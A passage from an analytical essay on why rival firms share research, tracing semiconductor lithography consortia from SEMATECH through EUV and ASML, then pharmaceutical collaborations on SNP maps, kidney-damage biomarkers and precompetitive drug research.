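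GCA, the American company that was the only supplier of steppers in the 1970s, lost its Japanese customers largely through poor service. A former GCA executive recalled that by 1980 these customers found its stepper unreliable, slow and hard to operate, and that GCA knew this but thought a machine good enough for Americans should be good enough for the Japanese. Nikon took a GCA machine apart to learn how it worked. Nikon's first prototype was poor, but Japanese chipmakers ran it beside GCA's machine in a factory for three or four years and helped Nikon improve it. By 1984 Nikon had 60 per cent of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30 per cent.

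The VLSI Project had given both Japanese toolmakers, Nikon and Canon, a start, although neither was a member. They delivered prototypes under contract, took no part in the members' discussions and received none of the research results. The contract covered only a fifth to a quarter of what Canon spent on its machine. Pieczulewski argues that the specifications were worth far more than the money, because each toolmaker learned from them what five very large customers would want to buy. The members could not keep the machines to themselves, and Nikon went on to dominate the market in Korea, where chipmakers were entering the memory business that the VLSI companies had led.

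SEMATECH concentrated its help on four kinds of equipment, including lithography. In June 1990 its members agreed to share plans, performance data and some development costs with their main American suppliers. GAO had interviewed executives at 31 suppliers, and 21 said American chipmakers usually dealt with them on a short-term basis. GAO suggested that Congress make further funding for SEMATECH depend on whether the members kept their agreement.

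None of this saved GCA, whose steppers SEMATECH had planned to buy and lend to its members. By 1993 the company had sold only a handful of machines in several years and was close to shutting down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*. A 1989 SEMATECH survey had found that members were increasingly using Japanese equipment in their most advanced factories. The likeliest explanation is that members could share the cost of improving an American stepper through the consortium, but each still chose its own machines, and none wanted to risk its production on a second-best one out of loyalty. GCA also had thin finances and a high cost of capital, which were common complaints among supplier executives.

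### Three chipmakers pay for EUV research

By the mid-1990s, engineers expected ordinary light to reach its limits within a few generations of chips. One of several possible replacements was extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to that of X-rays. American government laboratories had developed it in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme. From the early 1990s they spent about $25 million on advanced lithography with companies including Intel (Los Angeles Times, 1997), until the government cut off the money. Intel asked other chipmakers to share the cost, but they were reluctant. It then proposed the EUV LLC, a company in which chipmakers could buy stakes.

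Intel spent half a year or more looking for partners, according to Dunn's trade commentary *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. It signed up Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and the three companies were the largest American makers of logic chips. In March 1997 the EUV LLC made an agreement with three Department of Energy laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. The chipmakers would pay $250 million over three years to cover all of the laboratories' EUV costs, and other American companies could join for as little as $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997).

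Intel's role fits poorly with the idea that leading firms hold back from sharing. It was the world's largest chipmaker, and it spent months trying to persuade competitors to join. A leader whose advantage lies in its chip designs and manufacturing processes gives up little by sharing work on a machine it cannot build anyway. The firms that hesitated may simply have doubted that EUV would work.

Tech Monitor reported that the members were to hold the intellectual property rights. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a briefing for Congress, sets out the general rules for such agreements. The laboratory and its partner negotiate who will own each invention, and the government keeps a free licence for its own needs. Laboratories must give preference to partners that agree to manufacture substantially in the United States.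 Someone quoted in the Los Angeles Times thought that whoever controlled the rights would have "a significant competitive advantage". But the members made chips, so they had to license the technology to a toolmaker before they could use it. A toolmaker would have been very unlikely to develop such an expensive machine for only three customers.

The choice of toolmaker caused a political argument. The EUV LLC was negotiating licences with several companies, including Nikon, which already had half of the world stepper market, while American toolmakers together had less than a tenth. Critics said that Nikon could use technology developed in American public laboratories to eliminate what remained of the American industry. Defenders replied that the chipmakers were paying for the work and were entitled to the best supplier, and that export controls and the manufacturing rules gave enough protection.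 The argument was mainly about which toolmakers should have the technology, and much less about which chipmakers would eventually be able to buy the machines.

ASML, a Dutch toolmaker with about 10 per cent of the stepper market, signed a contract to take part in June 1999. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted that it was also working on a rival technique that used electron beams, so it had not yet committed to EUV alone. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker that had also backed the EUV LLC. The laboratories' agreement ran on to 2002, and Sandia Lab News reported that they were shifting their emphasis towards helping tool suppliers to commercialise the technology. At this point the members had rights in the research, the participating toolmakers could learn from it, and any other chipmaker would have to wait for a commercial product.

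Gwyn and Wurm (2008) claim in *EUV LLC* that without the company, American EUV research would have stopped in about 1997 and EUV would never have become an option for manufacturing. The first claim is plausible, since the government had already withdrawn its money. The second is harder to accept, because Schacht and McLoughlin reported in January 1998 that ASML had already invested substantially in EUV, more than a year before it joined the company. ASML might have made EUV usable in manufacturing later, or with other partners.

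### Masks and resists at Albany and imec

An EUV machine needs masks and resists that work with EUV light, and no toolmaker could supply all of these. SEMATECH took up much of the work of developing them in Albany, New York, where it had a five-year alliance. *Collaboration* (Polcari, 2005), a presentation by SEMATECH's president, describes two centres there. One developed mask blanks, the unpatterned plates from which masks are made, and the other tested resists. The mask centre would give its data to SEMATECH's members and its technology to commercial suppliers, which would sell the finished blanks.

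Consortium members learned early which materials worked, and any chipmaker could buy those materials later. Suppliers could develop resists to sell to the whole industry. SEMATECH's factory in Austin also let outside companies run projects there and keep the intellectual property, so shared and private research could take place in the same building.

Tech Design Forum's *Bringing fabless players into manufacturing research* (2010) reported that SEMATECH had narrowed its EUV work to concentrate on defect-free masks. The consortium considered power sources, optics, resist resolution and mask protection to be in reasonable shape. Qualcomm, which designs chips but has no factories, joined the mask project. SEMATECH's chief executive, Dan Armbrust, thought Qualcomm wanted to know what was coming and have some influence over it. SEMATECH was too optimistic about the light source. ASML (2012) reported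 in October of that year that the source still limited how many wafers its EUV machines could process, and it had just agreed to merge with Cymer, which made such sources.

Chipmakers could also do shared research at imec, a centre in Belgium. Its industrial affiliation programme dates from the early 1990s, when the cost of research facilities was rising with each generation of chips. Partners share the costs and results of the research. Luc Van den hove, imec's chief executive, said that the programme brought together "even the most fierce competitors", according to Electronic Design's *Collaboration will drive innovation* (2014). Early work included lithography with 193-nanometre light, the generation before EUV. By 2014 the partners included most of the world's leading chipmakers, among them Intel, Samsung, TSMC, Micron, SK Hynix, Toshiba and GlobalFoundries. They used imec for what Van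 den hove called precompetitive research, and turned the results into working production lines in-house.

Van den hove also wanted equipment and materials suppliers to be involved earlier and more closely, with imec as the hub. By then, collaboration among rival chipmakers had become hard to separate from collaboration with their suppliers. The rivals met at imec partly to find out, with the toolmakers present, what the next machines would have to do.

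### Chipmakers buy shares in ASML

In July 2012 ASML invited its customers to fund its research and buy shares in the company. Intel bought 15 per cent, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC 5 per cent and Samsung 3 per cent, for €3.85 billion in all. ASML passed all of that money on to its other shareholders through a share buyback rather than spending it on research (ASML 2012). The three chipmakers separately committed €1.38 billion to research over five years, of which Samsung promised €276 million and Intel and TSMC the rest. Accounts that add the two sums make the chipmakers' contribution to EUV look nearly four times as large as it was.

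The investors got very little control. A foundation held their shares, which carried votes only in exceptional circumstances, and they could not sell them freely at first. For six years, no customer could raise its holding above 19.9 per cent. The purpose, Semiconductor Digest reported, was to protect ASML's independence. The investors did not get exclusive use of the results either. When TSMC joined, ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said the technologies would benefit the whole industry and were "not restricted to our Co-Investment partners", according to ASML.

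The three rivals paid €1.38 billion towards a machine that any of their competitors could order. None of them was going to build an EUV machine alone, so contributing made sense for each if having the machine sooner was worth more than its contribution. For a company planning factories that cost billions, it could easily have been. The shares also reduced the problem of free riding. If a chipmaker that had paid nothing later bought ASML's machines, the investors would receive part of the profit through their shares. ASML didn't describe the stakes as compensation of this kind in its announcements, but they would have worked that way for as long as the investors held them.

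ASML kept its knowledge of how to build the machines, and the investors kept their chip processes.

### Goodall's three stages

Randy Goodall, a strategist at SEMATECH, thought that cooperation between competitors develops in a regular order. He presented this idea as the SEMATECH Collaboration Maturity Model at a conference in about 2006, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*. Competitors start with joint research into facts that may matter for future products, and many go no further. Some move on to jointly developing applications that they all want, once they realise that they are "doing pretty much the same thing behind closed doors". In the last stage, they work together on current production and use what they learn to guide new research. Goodall considered this stage the most mature and potentially the most rewarding.

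He said the first challenge in managing a consortium was agreeing where to draw the precompetitive boundary, because leaders, followers and companies in the middle want different things from the consortium. Members also argued about how far ahead to look. Some wanted research ten years from production, and others wanted it 18 to 24 months away. A consortium also had to let a few members pursue a project that did not interest the rest.

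Goodall was speaking for SEMATECH and cited its own figures. He said that it had delivered $2 billion in value to its members over five years, an annual return of 540 per cent. Together these figures imply that members paid in roughly $75 million a year, but both depend on how SEMATECH valued what members received. Independent checks were rare, and the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) found only three studies of the consortium with any claim to rigour.

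SEMATECH itself had not followed this order. Its founding plan for joint production lines was close to Goodall's last stage, and it soon retreated from that plan. But by 2005 its members were cooperating on production in a way they had resisted in the 1980s. Polcari reported that they compared their factories' yield (the share of chips that work), production time and staffing. He credited these comparisons and related meetings with a 20 per cent rise in productivity over two years, though that figure is SEMATECH's own. This only partly supports Goodall, because the comparison Polcari displayed covered factories using 200-millimetre wafers between 1999 and 2002, when the industry was moving to 300 millimetres. A company can reveal the yield of an ageing factory without revealing how its newest one works.

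The middle stage fits less well. By 2005 several chipmakers were jointly developing manufacturing processes, which SEMATECH's founders had refused to share, but in small alliances. AMD, Infineon and Samsung worked with IBM, while Freescale, Philips, STMicroelectronics and TSMC worked together at Crolles in France. A company keeps more of its advantage when it shares a process with three partners than with a whole consortium. Goodall's allowance for smaller groups within a consortium partly covers this. But his stages describe how close the shared work comes to production and barely address how many rivals take part, which seems to have mattered more here.

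### What followed SEMATECH

SEMATECH lasted about another decade after it reached joint work on production. Large members, including Intel and Samsung, left, and in 2015 the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed what remained. This suggests that joint work on production is not the mature and rewarding end of the process, since a consortium that reached it should have been fairly secure.

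The big chipmakers that left had other places to share research. Intel and Samsung were both partners of imec in 2014, and both had recently paid for research at ASML. They probably also had less need for an organisation that had grown up around helping American suppliers. There were also fewer companies to share with. Mark Adams, the president of Micron, said in 2014 that the memory business had once had 40 companies and now had four of any size. A small group of very large customers can deal with a toolmaker directly. Goodall's stages only run forwards, so they do not cover a consortium that loses its purpose because suppliers and other laboratories have taken over its work.

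imec survived the same consolidation. One likely reason is that it is a research centre in its own right, and a company that leaves one of its programmes does not take away part of the organisation. Public support has helped too, so its survival is not a clean test of the programme model.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a shared research centre run as a public-private consortium. The Commerce Department chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to operate it, and planned an EUV facility at Albany. In August 2025, under a new administration, the department moved to take back $7.4 billion intended for Natcast, arguing that the previous administration had no authority to set the company up. The dispute was about legal authority and control of public money, so it is weak evidence about what chipmakers were willing to share. It does show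 that a consortium is vulnerable when the government is its main funder, unlike SEMATECH, whose members matched the public money it received.

The newest EUV machines are called high-NA, for high numerical aperture, because their optics gather light over a wider angle, which lets them print finer lines. At the start of 2026, the arrangement for these machines was much like the earlier one. ASML builds and sells them. In 2024 it opened a laboratory with imec in the Netherlands where chipmakers and makers of masks and resists could work with a high-NA machine before they had their own. By the end of 2025, Intel and SK Hynix had installed machines at their own sites. Chipmakers could learn the machine's basic behaviour together at the shared laboratory, but each worked out privately how to make money with it.

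### Rivals with the same machine

Chipmakers were competing in this way before EUV. AMD's lithography manager told Pieczulewski that AMD and Intel were in Japan at the same time to test the same two kinds of stepper for the next generation of chips. The two companies reached completely different conclusions about which to use. In the previous generation, AMD had also gained an advantage from ASML machines that Intel could have bought too. The machines aligned each layer more accurately on the one below, which let AMD pack its transistors closer together.

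A chipmaker also has to decide how much of the surrounding work to keep in-house. In 1995 IBM, Intel and Motorola still made their own masks, while AMD, Digital Equipment and Texas Instruments bought theirs. Digital and Texas Instruments had switched within the previous five years, saying that their own mask shops were expensive and no longer gave them a competitive advantage. Their reasons are unusually direct evidence for the sharing inequality because the firms themselves said what they stood to lose. The split is also evidence that firms in the same industry can disagree at the same time about what is worth keeping.

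EUV left chipmakers with only one supplier, ASML, but they still differed considerably in how they used its machines. Although Intel had led the EUV LLC and bought the largest stake in ASML, TSMC and Samsung put EUV into volume production several years before Intel did. Funding the research gave Intel no lasting lead over rivals that could buy the machines.

This history fits the sideways version of the claim better than SEMATECH's early years did. Specialised suppliers took over the development of lithography tools, and the consortia moved on to masks, resists and comparisons between factories. Rising costs drove much of the change, as the version based on cost and rivalry would predict, so the two explanations are hard to separate here. The outcome is also not quite the same as sharing, because research that began in public laboratories and among rival chipmakers ended up inside ASML, which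 sells the machine but keeps the knowledge of how to build it.

Chipmakers therefore depend on a single company for these machines, and *How ASML Got EUV* describes access to them as a major geopolitical concern. A chipmaker that cannot buy one is unlikely to be able to build its own, given that Hitachi gave up in 1993, when the machines were far simpler.

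## Drug companies begin to share biomarkers, 1999 to 2010

A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body of disease, drug effect or harm. A drug company with a good one can drop a dangerous compound earlier than its rivals or choose the patients most likely to benefit from a drug. In February 2010 Laura Esserman, who directed a breast cancer centre in San Francisco, told an Institute of Medicine workshop that researchers may need ten times as many patients to get an answer if they cannot sort them by biomarker. A company that alone had such a marker would have a reason to keep it secret.

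A company can use a private biomarker for its own decisions, such as which of ten compounds to develop further, but the marker is harder to use as evidence to a regulator that a drug is safe. The regulator will want to know whether other laboratories get the same readings and whether the marker works for other companies' drugs, and one company usually has data only on its own. Formal acceptance of a biomarker for a stated use is called qualification. Raymond Woosley, who ran the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit organisation that brings companies and regulators together, told the same workshop that the aim of sharing was for both companies and regulators to agree on which methods were qualified.

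This changes the sharing inequality. The original version treated the rest of a result's value as the same whether or not the firm shared it. With biomarkers, sharing can add to that value by making acceptance more likely. If G is the expected gain from wider acceptance, a firm shares when

C(1 − 1/n) + G > A

In the earlier example, four firms declined to share a $10 million project because sharing would have saved each firm only $7.5 million and lost it a $20 million advantage. If a regulator's acceptance is worth $40 million to each firm, and sharing raises the chance of acceptance from one in four to three in four, then G is $20 million. Sharing is now worth $27.5 million to each firm, more than the advantage it gives up, so the firms share. These numbers are also invented, but they show why companies might share a biomarker that each could easily afford to develop alone. For a marker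 that a company uses only in-house, G is close to zero and the original inequality applies.

### Paying to keep genetic markers public

Drug companies' first big joint project of this kind was a map of genetic markers. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and any two people's sequences are about 99.9 per cent the same. Many of the differences are single-letter changes called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). In the late 1990s companies hoped that SNPs would show who was likely to develop a disease such as diabetes, and who would respond well or badly to a drug.

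In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories, a large maker of diagnostic tests, announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a biotechnology company in Paris, to build two private databases of SNPs and patent the useful ones. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how researchers and drug companies responded. That September, after a discussion led by Alan Williamson, a vice president of the drug company Merck, an advisory council to the American government's genome programme resolved to create a public collection of SNPs. Merck had taken a similar approach since 1994, paying university researchers to publish fragments of gene sequence that biotechnology companies were trying to patent by the thousand.

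The SNP Consortium started work in April 1999. Its founding members were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham, together with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Each company promised $3 million over two years and the trust promised $14 million, covering the $44 million budget, according to the consortium's summary for American officials (SNP Consortium, 1999). IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech had joined by 2000. BioWorld, a trade publication, called the project "pre-competitive" at its launch.

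The consortium hired academic laboratories to do the work. Three sequencing centres read DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry and looked for places where single letters differed, and a laboratory at Stanford helped to work out where each SNP lay on the genome. The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least 150,000 of them, and it far exceeded that goal. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, who sat on its scientific committee, said it had mapped 1.25 million, although later in the same talk he said close to 1.5 million. *Openness as infrastructure* reports a final total of 1.8 million SNPs released and contributions of more than $50 million.

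*New Paradigms in Industry* (Morgan, 2003), the published version of his talk, compares the consortium's $44 million budget with Glaxo's estimate that a map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it $250 million. On those figures, Glaxo paid $3 million for a much better map than it could have made alone for $250 million. Sharing the cost explains only part of the difference. The consortium planned to place about three-quarters of its mapped SNPs by matching them, by computer, to the sequence being produced by the public Human Genome Project, which governments and charities had paid for. Glaxo's estimate may also have assumed slower methods.

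### Why the companies did not simply wait

The consortium released each batch of SNPs to everyone at once, so members got no head start from the research they had paid for. A company that had contributed nothing could use the map on the same day, and might reasonably have asked why it should join. Merck does not appear in the consortium's list of founders or in a list of members from 2000, although Williamson had argued for a public collection.

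In its 1999 presentation, the consortium listed the alternatives it had considered. Companies could have waited for academic researchers, but the consortium judged existing projects too slow and not good enough. They could also have left the work to specialised firms and bought licences afterwards. Each drug company would then have had to buy licences from whoever owned the SNPs it needed, possibly from several owners.

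The consortium filed patent applications on its SNPs as it found them, to keep others from patenting them. If it had released SNPs before mapping them, another firm could have used the information to help patent them. Morgan said executives did not want to tell their boards that they had spent a lot of money on data and now had to buy it back. Filing established the date of each discovery. Once the consortium had mapped a SNP, it converted the application into a statutory invention registration, which made the discovery public and gave up the right to a patent. The registration counted against anyone who tried to patent the same SNP after the original filing date.

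The law professor Rebecca Eisenberg (2000) pointed out in *Genomics in the public domain* that the delay forced researchers who needed a SNP immediately to go to a private collection. It also kept rivals from knowing which SNPs the consortium had already found, and so which were still worth trying to patent. The public Human Genome Project, by contrast, expected its laboratories to release sequence data within 24 hours. The SNP Consortium also wanted open data, but was willing to wait about three months if that kept others from patenting the SNPs.

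The members had two further reasons to make the map public. First, competitors that produce data and share it only among themselves can run into antitrust trouble, especially in the United States, and Morgan said that avoiding this was part of the appeal of releasing everything. Second, the members hoped eventually to sell drugs that worked only in patients with certain genetic markers, and a regulator would approve such a drug only if it trusted the test for the marker. According to Eisenberg, they thought approval would be easier if the test used public markers that other scientists could check and challenge. This is the gain called G above, and the companies expected it years before they had any such drug to submit.

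Sturdy argues that the companies made their decision mainly to stop biotechnology firms from gaining power over them, and that public spirit had little to do with it. Their earlier deals support him, because they suggest that the companies did not object to private genetic data when they had access to it themselves. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one biotechnology company's gene fragments. Hoffmann-La Roche put $70 million into a partnership with another firm the next year, and in 1997 Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly preparing a private SNP venture of its own. All three later helped to found the SNP Consortium.

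Eisenberg noticed that the organisations praising open data were often behind in collecting it. The SNP Consortium started late, and a firm that is unlikely to win exclusive rights loses little by making sure nobody else gets them. For most of these companies, the realistic alternative to sharing was that Abbott or some other firm would own the result, whereas the inequality compares sharing a result with keeping it to oneself.

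Williamson wrote that research tools "are generally 'pre-competitive' for the pharmaceutical companies". His industry made its money from drugs and used SNPs to find them. A biotechnology firm that sold access to a SNP database would probably have disagreed.

Drug companies treated specialised suppliers in almost the opposite way to chipmakers. Chipmakers paid for research on EUV lithography and let ASML own the resulting machine, whereas drug companies paid for research on SNPs so that no supplier could own the results. This is probably because a lithography machine is extremely hard to build even with all the research available, so chipmakers needed a company to build it. A SNP doesn't need to be manufactured, so anybody can use it once a laboratory has found and published it, and a patent holder would only have charged for access. The arrival of specialised suppliers, one sign of a maturing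 industry, can therefore push firms towards sharing research as well as make sharing unnecessary.

Sturdy calls the companies' support for public data a remarkable turnaround. In the 1960s drug companies had largely refused to work with inventions patented by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, because the agency would not license them exclusively. Sturdy slightly overstates the contrast. A company that develops a drug from a government invention has to pay for years of trials, and without exclusive rights a competitor could sell the same drug, but no company needed exclusive rights to a SNP to use it. In both decades, the companies may have wanted to own drugs and have cheap access to everything else.

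Patent law later removed part of the threat. In 1998 the American patent office had granted a patent on gene fragments whose main use was in research. After protests from scientists and from Merck, the office adopted stricter guidelines in 2001 that required a "substantial" use, and an appeals court took the same view in 2005. By then, Sturdy writes, even the most confident private competitors had accepted that they might as well release their SNPs. The public map and the law had both reduced the advantage of owning this kind of data exclusively.

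### Seven signs of kidney damage

The SNP Consortium produced raw material for biomarkers, whereas the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium tried to get finished biomarkers accepted, starting with signs that a drug was damaging the kidneys. It grew out of a programme that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, began in 2004 to modernise how companies test new medicines. C-Path, which launched the consortium, was founded in 2005 to support that programme.

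Drug companies look for kidney damage in animals before they give a new compound to people. The usual test measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop filtering properly. But a kidney can be damaged considerably before that happens. Several proteins appear in urine earlier. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*, a set of expert recommendations, describes urine markers that can reveal structural damage to the kidney when creatinine has not risen.

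Companies had been developing tests for such proteins separately. In the consortium they tested each other's assays (laboratory procedures for measuring a substance). This was a demanding check because an assay may depend on the habits and equipment of the laboratory that invented it. In such a study, researchers give some animals a compound known to harm the kidney, then compare the level of the protein in their urine with the condition of their kidney tissue under a microscope. A good marker rises in the animals with kidney damage and stays low in the rest, including those given a compound that harms another organ.

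*Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* (Goldman, Compton and Mittleman, 2013) reports that eighteen drug companies took part, with advice from FDA scientists, and identified seven markers: albumin, clusterin, cystatin C, trefoil factor-3, β2-microglobulin, kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1) and total protein in the urine. According to *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children*, total protein reflects damage to the glomeruli, the kidney's filters, while KIM-1 is specific to the first stretch of the tubules, the fine tubes that carry the filtered fluid. Albumin, β2-microglobulin and cystatin C may reflect damage in either place. Clusterin may indicate injury to the first or last stretch of a tubule, and trefoil factor-3 comes from the ducts into which the tubules drain. A set of markers can therefore suggest where a compound is harming the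 kidney, which creatinine cannot.

In 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), accepted all seven markers for use in preclinical studies, the tests that come before human trials. Japan's regulator also accepted them. A company could now offer the markers as evidence about kidney damage in animals, but acceptance in human trials needed separate research. Some accounts are less careful, such as *Nephrotoxicity of Herbal Medicine and Its Prevention*, which counts eight markers and gives their use as both preclinical and clinical. The regulators accepted the eighth, renal papillary antigen-1, in 2010, as part of a second application from another organisation, HESI.

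The FDA did not accept a panel of kidney markers for human trials until 2018, and then only for healthy volunteers in phase 1, the earliest stage of testing in people. Three of the panel's six markers, clusterin, cystatin C and KIM-1, were on the 2008 list. This limited acceptance in people came ten years after acceptance in animals, even though companies and regulators had worked together from the start. One company working alone would probably have found it harder to get the markers accepted.

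Companies told the FDA that they were using the markers extensively, both on new compounds and on promising ones they had dropped as too risky. The second use shows how sharing a tool can raise the value of what a company keeps private. A firm could use the markers to reassess its abandoned compounds without rivals learning which ones it was testing. However, Goldman and colleagues give no figures for how many compounds companies revived. All three authors also ran partnerships of the kind they were assessing, including Carolyn Compton, who headed C-Path.

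Free riding was possible here too, since any company could use a qualified marker even if it had not helped to qualify it. But consortium members had helped to choose which markers went forward and had learned to run the assays before anyone else. The regulators' involvement also made membership more attractive. Bernard Munos of Eli Lilly told the February 2010 workshop that companies were reluctant to begin studies that they might have to repeat if the regulator later wrote requirements the studies did not meet. Members could at least ask the FDA's scientists what would persuade them.

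### Data from patients

Two other projects used data from people, which brought them closer to the drugs companies sell than the work on kidney markers in animals. In one, the Biomarkers Consortium, a partnership between the NIH, drug companies and other organisations, pooled data from several companies' diabetes trials to study adiponectin, a hormone released by fat tissue, as a possible early sign of whether a drug was working. The companies had already paid for the trials, so the study needed little new spending, but they had to let others analyse results from their own drugs. The reason to share was much the same as with the kidney assays. A marker that predicts the effect of one company's drug may work only for that drug, and checking this requires data from other drugs.

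The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which the NIH runs with support from drug companies, collects brain scans and other measurements from volunteers instead of reusing data from company trials. Alzheimer's disease develops slowly, and a company planning a trial needs to know how fast patients would decline without a new drug. C-Path later pooled records of more than 6,000 patients from 21 trials and combined them with the initiative's data and published research to model how the disease progresses. In 2011 the EMA also accepted the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, as a measure for choosing patients for Alzheimer's trials. Goldman and colleagues say this gave every company a way to keep people with other kinds of dementia out of its trials.

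These companies could compete to find an Alzheimer's drug while using the same scans to decide whom to test it on. None of them gave up much by sharing a way to measure whether a drug was failing, and by then many of their drugs had failed. According to an analysis presented at the February 2010 workshop, only about 11 per cent of the compounds that ten large companies first tested in people between 1991 and 2000 reached the market.

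### What Pfizer was prepared to share

In July 2010 the Institute of Medicine held another workshop, on joint research in genomics. Aidan Power, who headed molecular medicine at Pfizer, said that basic biology, the understanding of disease, biomarkers that predict how a disease will develop and even drug responses could all be precompetitive. A few years earlier, he said, Pfizer would have treated chemistry, the execution of its work and the quality of its products as competitive, but even these "may not be inviolate". The Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) adds that proposals for consortia in at least some of these areas had attracted interest from drug companies.

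This is good evidence that a senior manager at one of the world's largest drug companies thought the boundary of precompetitive research had moved outward and would keep moving. It also makes Springer's similar account of Janssen more believable, because it comes from a different company. It is weaker evidence about chemistry, because interest in a proposal did not commit Pfizer to anything. The organisers had also invited speakers to discuss how to make joint research work, so they were unlikely to choose a manager who thought Pfizer should share less.

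Power's reasons were mostly financial. Pfizer used to patent everything, he said, but obtaining and defending patents was expensive and "we can't afford to do that anymore". The company was cutting its own research infrastructure to free funds for joint ventures, and he expected shared research to grow at the expense of in-house work. Speakers at the February workshop reported that Pfizer planned to reduce its research spending by $3 billion by 2012 and that AstraZeneca had cut 3,500 research jobs. Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly said that budget pressure had driven companies "to play together more than to compete".

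These statements support the version of the claim in which the boundary moves with cost and rivalry. The drug industry was no longer young in 1999, so maturity alone does not explain why so much changed by 2010. But money was not the only reason companies shared. Power also said that they could not fully understand disease on their own and needed what universities and government laboratories knew. They would still need that knowledge if their budgets grew again. The sharing inequality leaves out this reason because it assumes that each firm could do the whole project alone if it were willing to pay.

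Setting up a consortium was slow. Power said that the Biomarkers Consortium and another one, on serious side effects of drugs, had each taken at least 18 months to get going, because so many parties had to agree on a contract. The members have to settle, for example, what a newcomer receives and what happens if one of them contributes less than the others. The SNP Consortium had taken about as long, roughly 19 months from the advisory council's resolution to the launch. The inequality leaves out the drawback of such a delay, which is greatest for small projects because they might otherwise be finished before the contract was agreed.

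Power said company lawyers were changing their view of what needed a patent, but only under pressure. He did not claim that everyone at Pfizer agreed about where the line should be. Eck thought companies could easily share software they had written for their own use, since giving it away would put them at no disadvantage. The Institute of Medicine's *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) records that several speakers wanted to go much further and share early clinical tests of new drugs, an idea that became a formal proposal in 2011.

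Some rivals also worked together on projects they did not consider precompetitive. Merck and AstraZeneca had each contributed an experimental cancer drug to a joint trial of the combination. Pearl Huang, who arranged the collaboration for Merck, told the February workshop that it would give the partners "a huge competitive advantage" if it succeeded. The companies shared the costs and decisions only with each other. A count of joint projects between rivals would include this one, even though its purpose was to win customers from other companies.

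### What LabCorp was not

Marcia Eisenberg, a senior vice president of LabCorp, spoke at the same July workshop as Power and described a very different industry. LabCorp was one of the two large American companies that run medical tests for doctors and hospitals, and it reported more than 1.2 million results a day. Testing companies already used many of the same control samples, names and reporting formats, often because the government required it. But LabCorp had rarely, if ever, joined a collaboration voluntarily.

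She thought testing companies could easily share more about their internal quality systems, how they handle errors and how they report unexpected findings. She thought details of their assays would be much harder to share, because "this is how we're competitive". Standard procedures for running a test and the format in which a company interprets the result for a doctor would also be much harder. Rival laboratories often used the same technology, so their procedures set them apart. Chipmakers similarly bought the same lithography machines and competed on how well they used them.

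Eisenberg saw no problem with sharing much of the information about procedures, but said LabCorp's legal and compliance staff would disagree. Her account describes what LabCorp's lawyers would allow more than it estimates what the company stood to lose. Their reluctance was probably more than habit, though, because a laboratory that published its best procedures would be teaching its competitors to provide the same service.

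Drug companies had won acceptance for their kidney markers partly by testing each other's assays, which is close to what Eisenberg said her company would resist. An assay helps Pfizer decide which drug to develop, and a rival with the same assay still has to find a drug. LabCorp's customers, however, pay for the assay itself. Abbott's attempt to own SNPs makes sense for the same reason, since Abbott sold diagnostic tests, whereas the founders of the SNP Consortium mostly wanted to use SNPs.

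Power made a milder version of this point when he said that universities, diagnostic companies and drug companies might each set the boundary of precompetitive research differently. Such differences are awkward for consortia whose members are all in one business. Drug companies that agree a biomarker is precompetitive are describing their own market accurately, but they may also be agreeing to give away something that another company hoped to sell them.

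## Drug companies test how far sharing can go, 2010 to 2026

In 2011 drug researchers generally counted work as precompetitive until a company patented an optimised lead compound, a molecule refined enough to seem worth developing into a drug. That year's review *Common characteristics of open source software development and applicability for drug discovery* suggested that open research beyond this point might make sense only for neglected diseases. Power had talked at Pfizer about sharing rather more, but only as a possibility in principle.

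*The Precompetitive Space* (Norman, Edwards and colleagues, March 2011) described a meeting in Toronto at which companies, governments, patient groups and public funders started a partnership, soon named Arch2POCM. The partnership would choose "pioneer" disease targets and test lead compounds against them in patients. It aimed for proof of clinical mechanism, which is evidence in people that acting on a target has the expected effect. The compounds would carry no patents. The group planned to meet again in April to write a business plan for producing two positive results a year.

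That was ambitious. One of the four, Chas Bountra of Oxford University, later said that almost nine in ten new molecules fail once they reach patients. At that rate the partnership would have needed to start nearly twenty compounds a year, though perhaps fewer, because proof of mechanism is an easier test than approval.

### The argument from repeated failure

The main argument for sharing is that many companies work on the same targets in parallel and in secret, so each pays to discover the same failure. Bountra, a former head of biology at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), made this argument in C&I's *Affordable drugs, faster* (2018). Simon Ward, another former GSK scientist, said companies had all struggled with psychiatric drug programmes "and then all failed together". He said nobody goes first because companies won't pay for early work on a target until someone has validated it, and nobody will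 pay for the laboratory tools needed to validate it without some confidence in the target.

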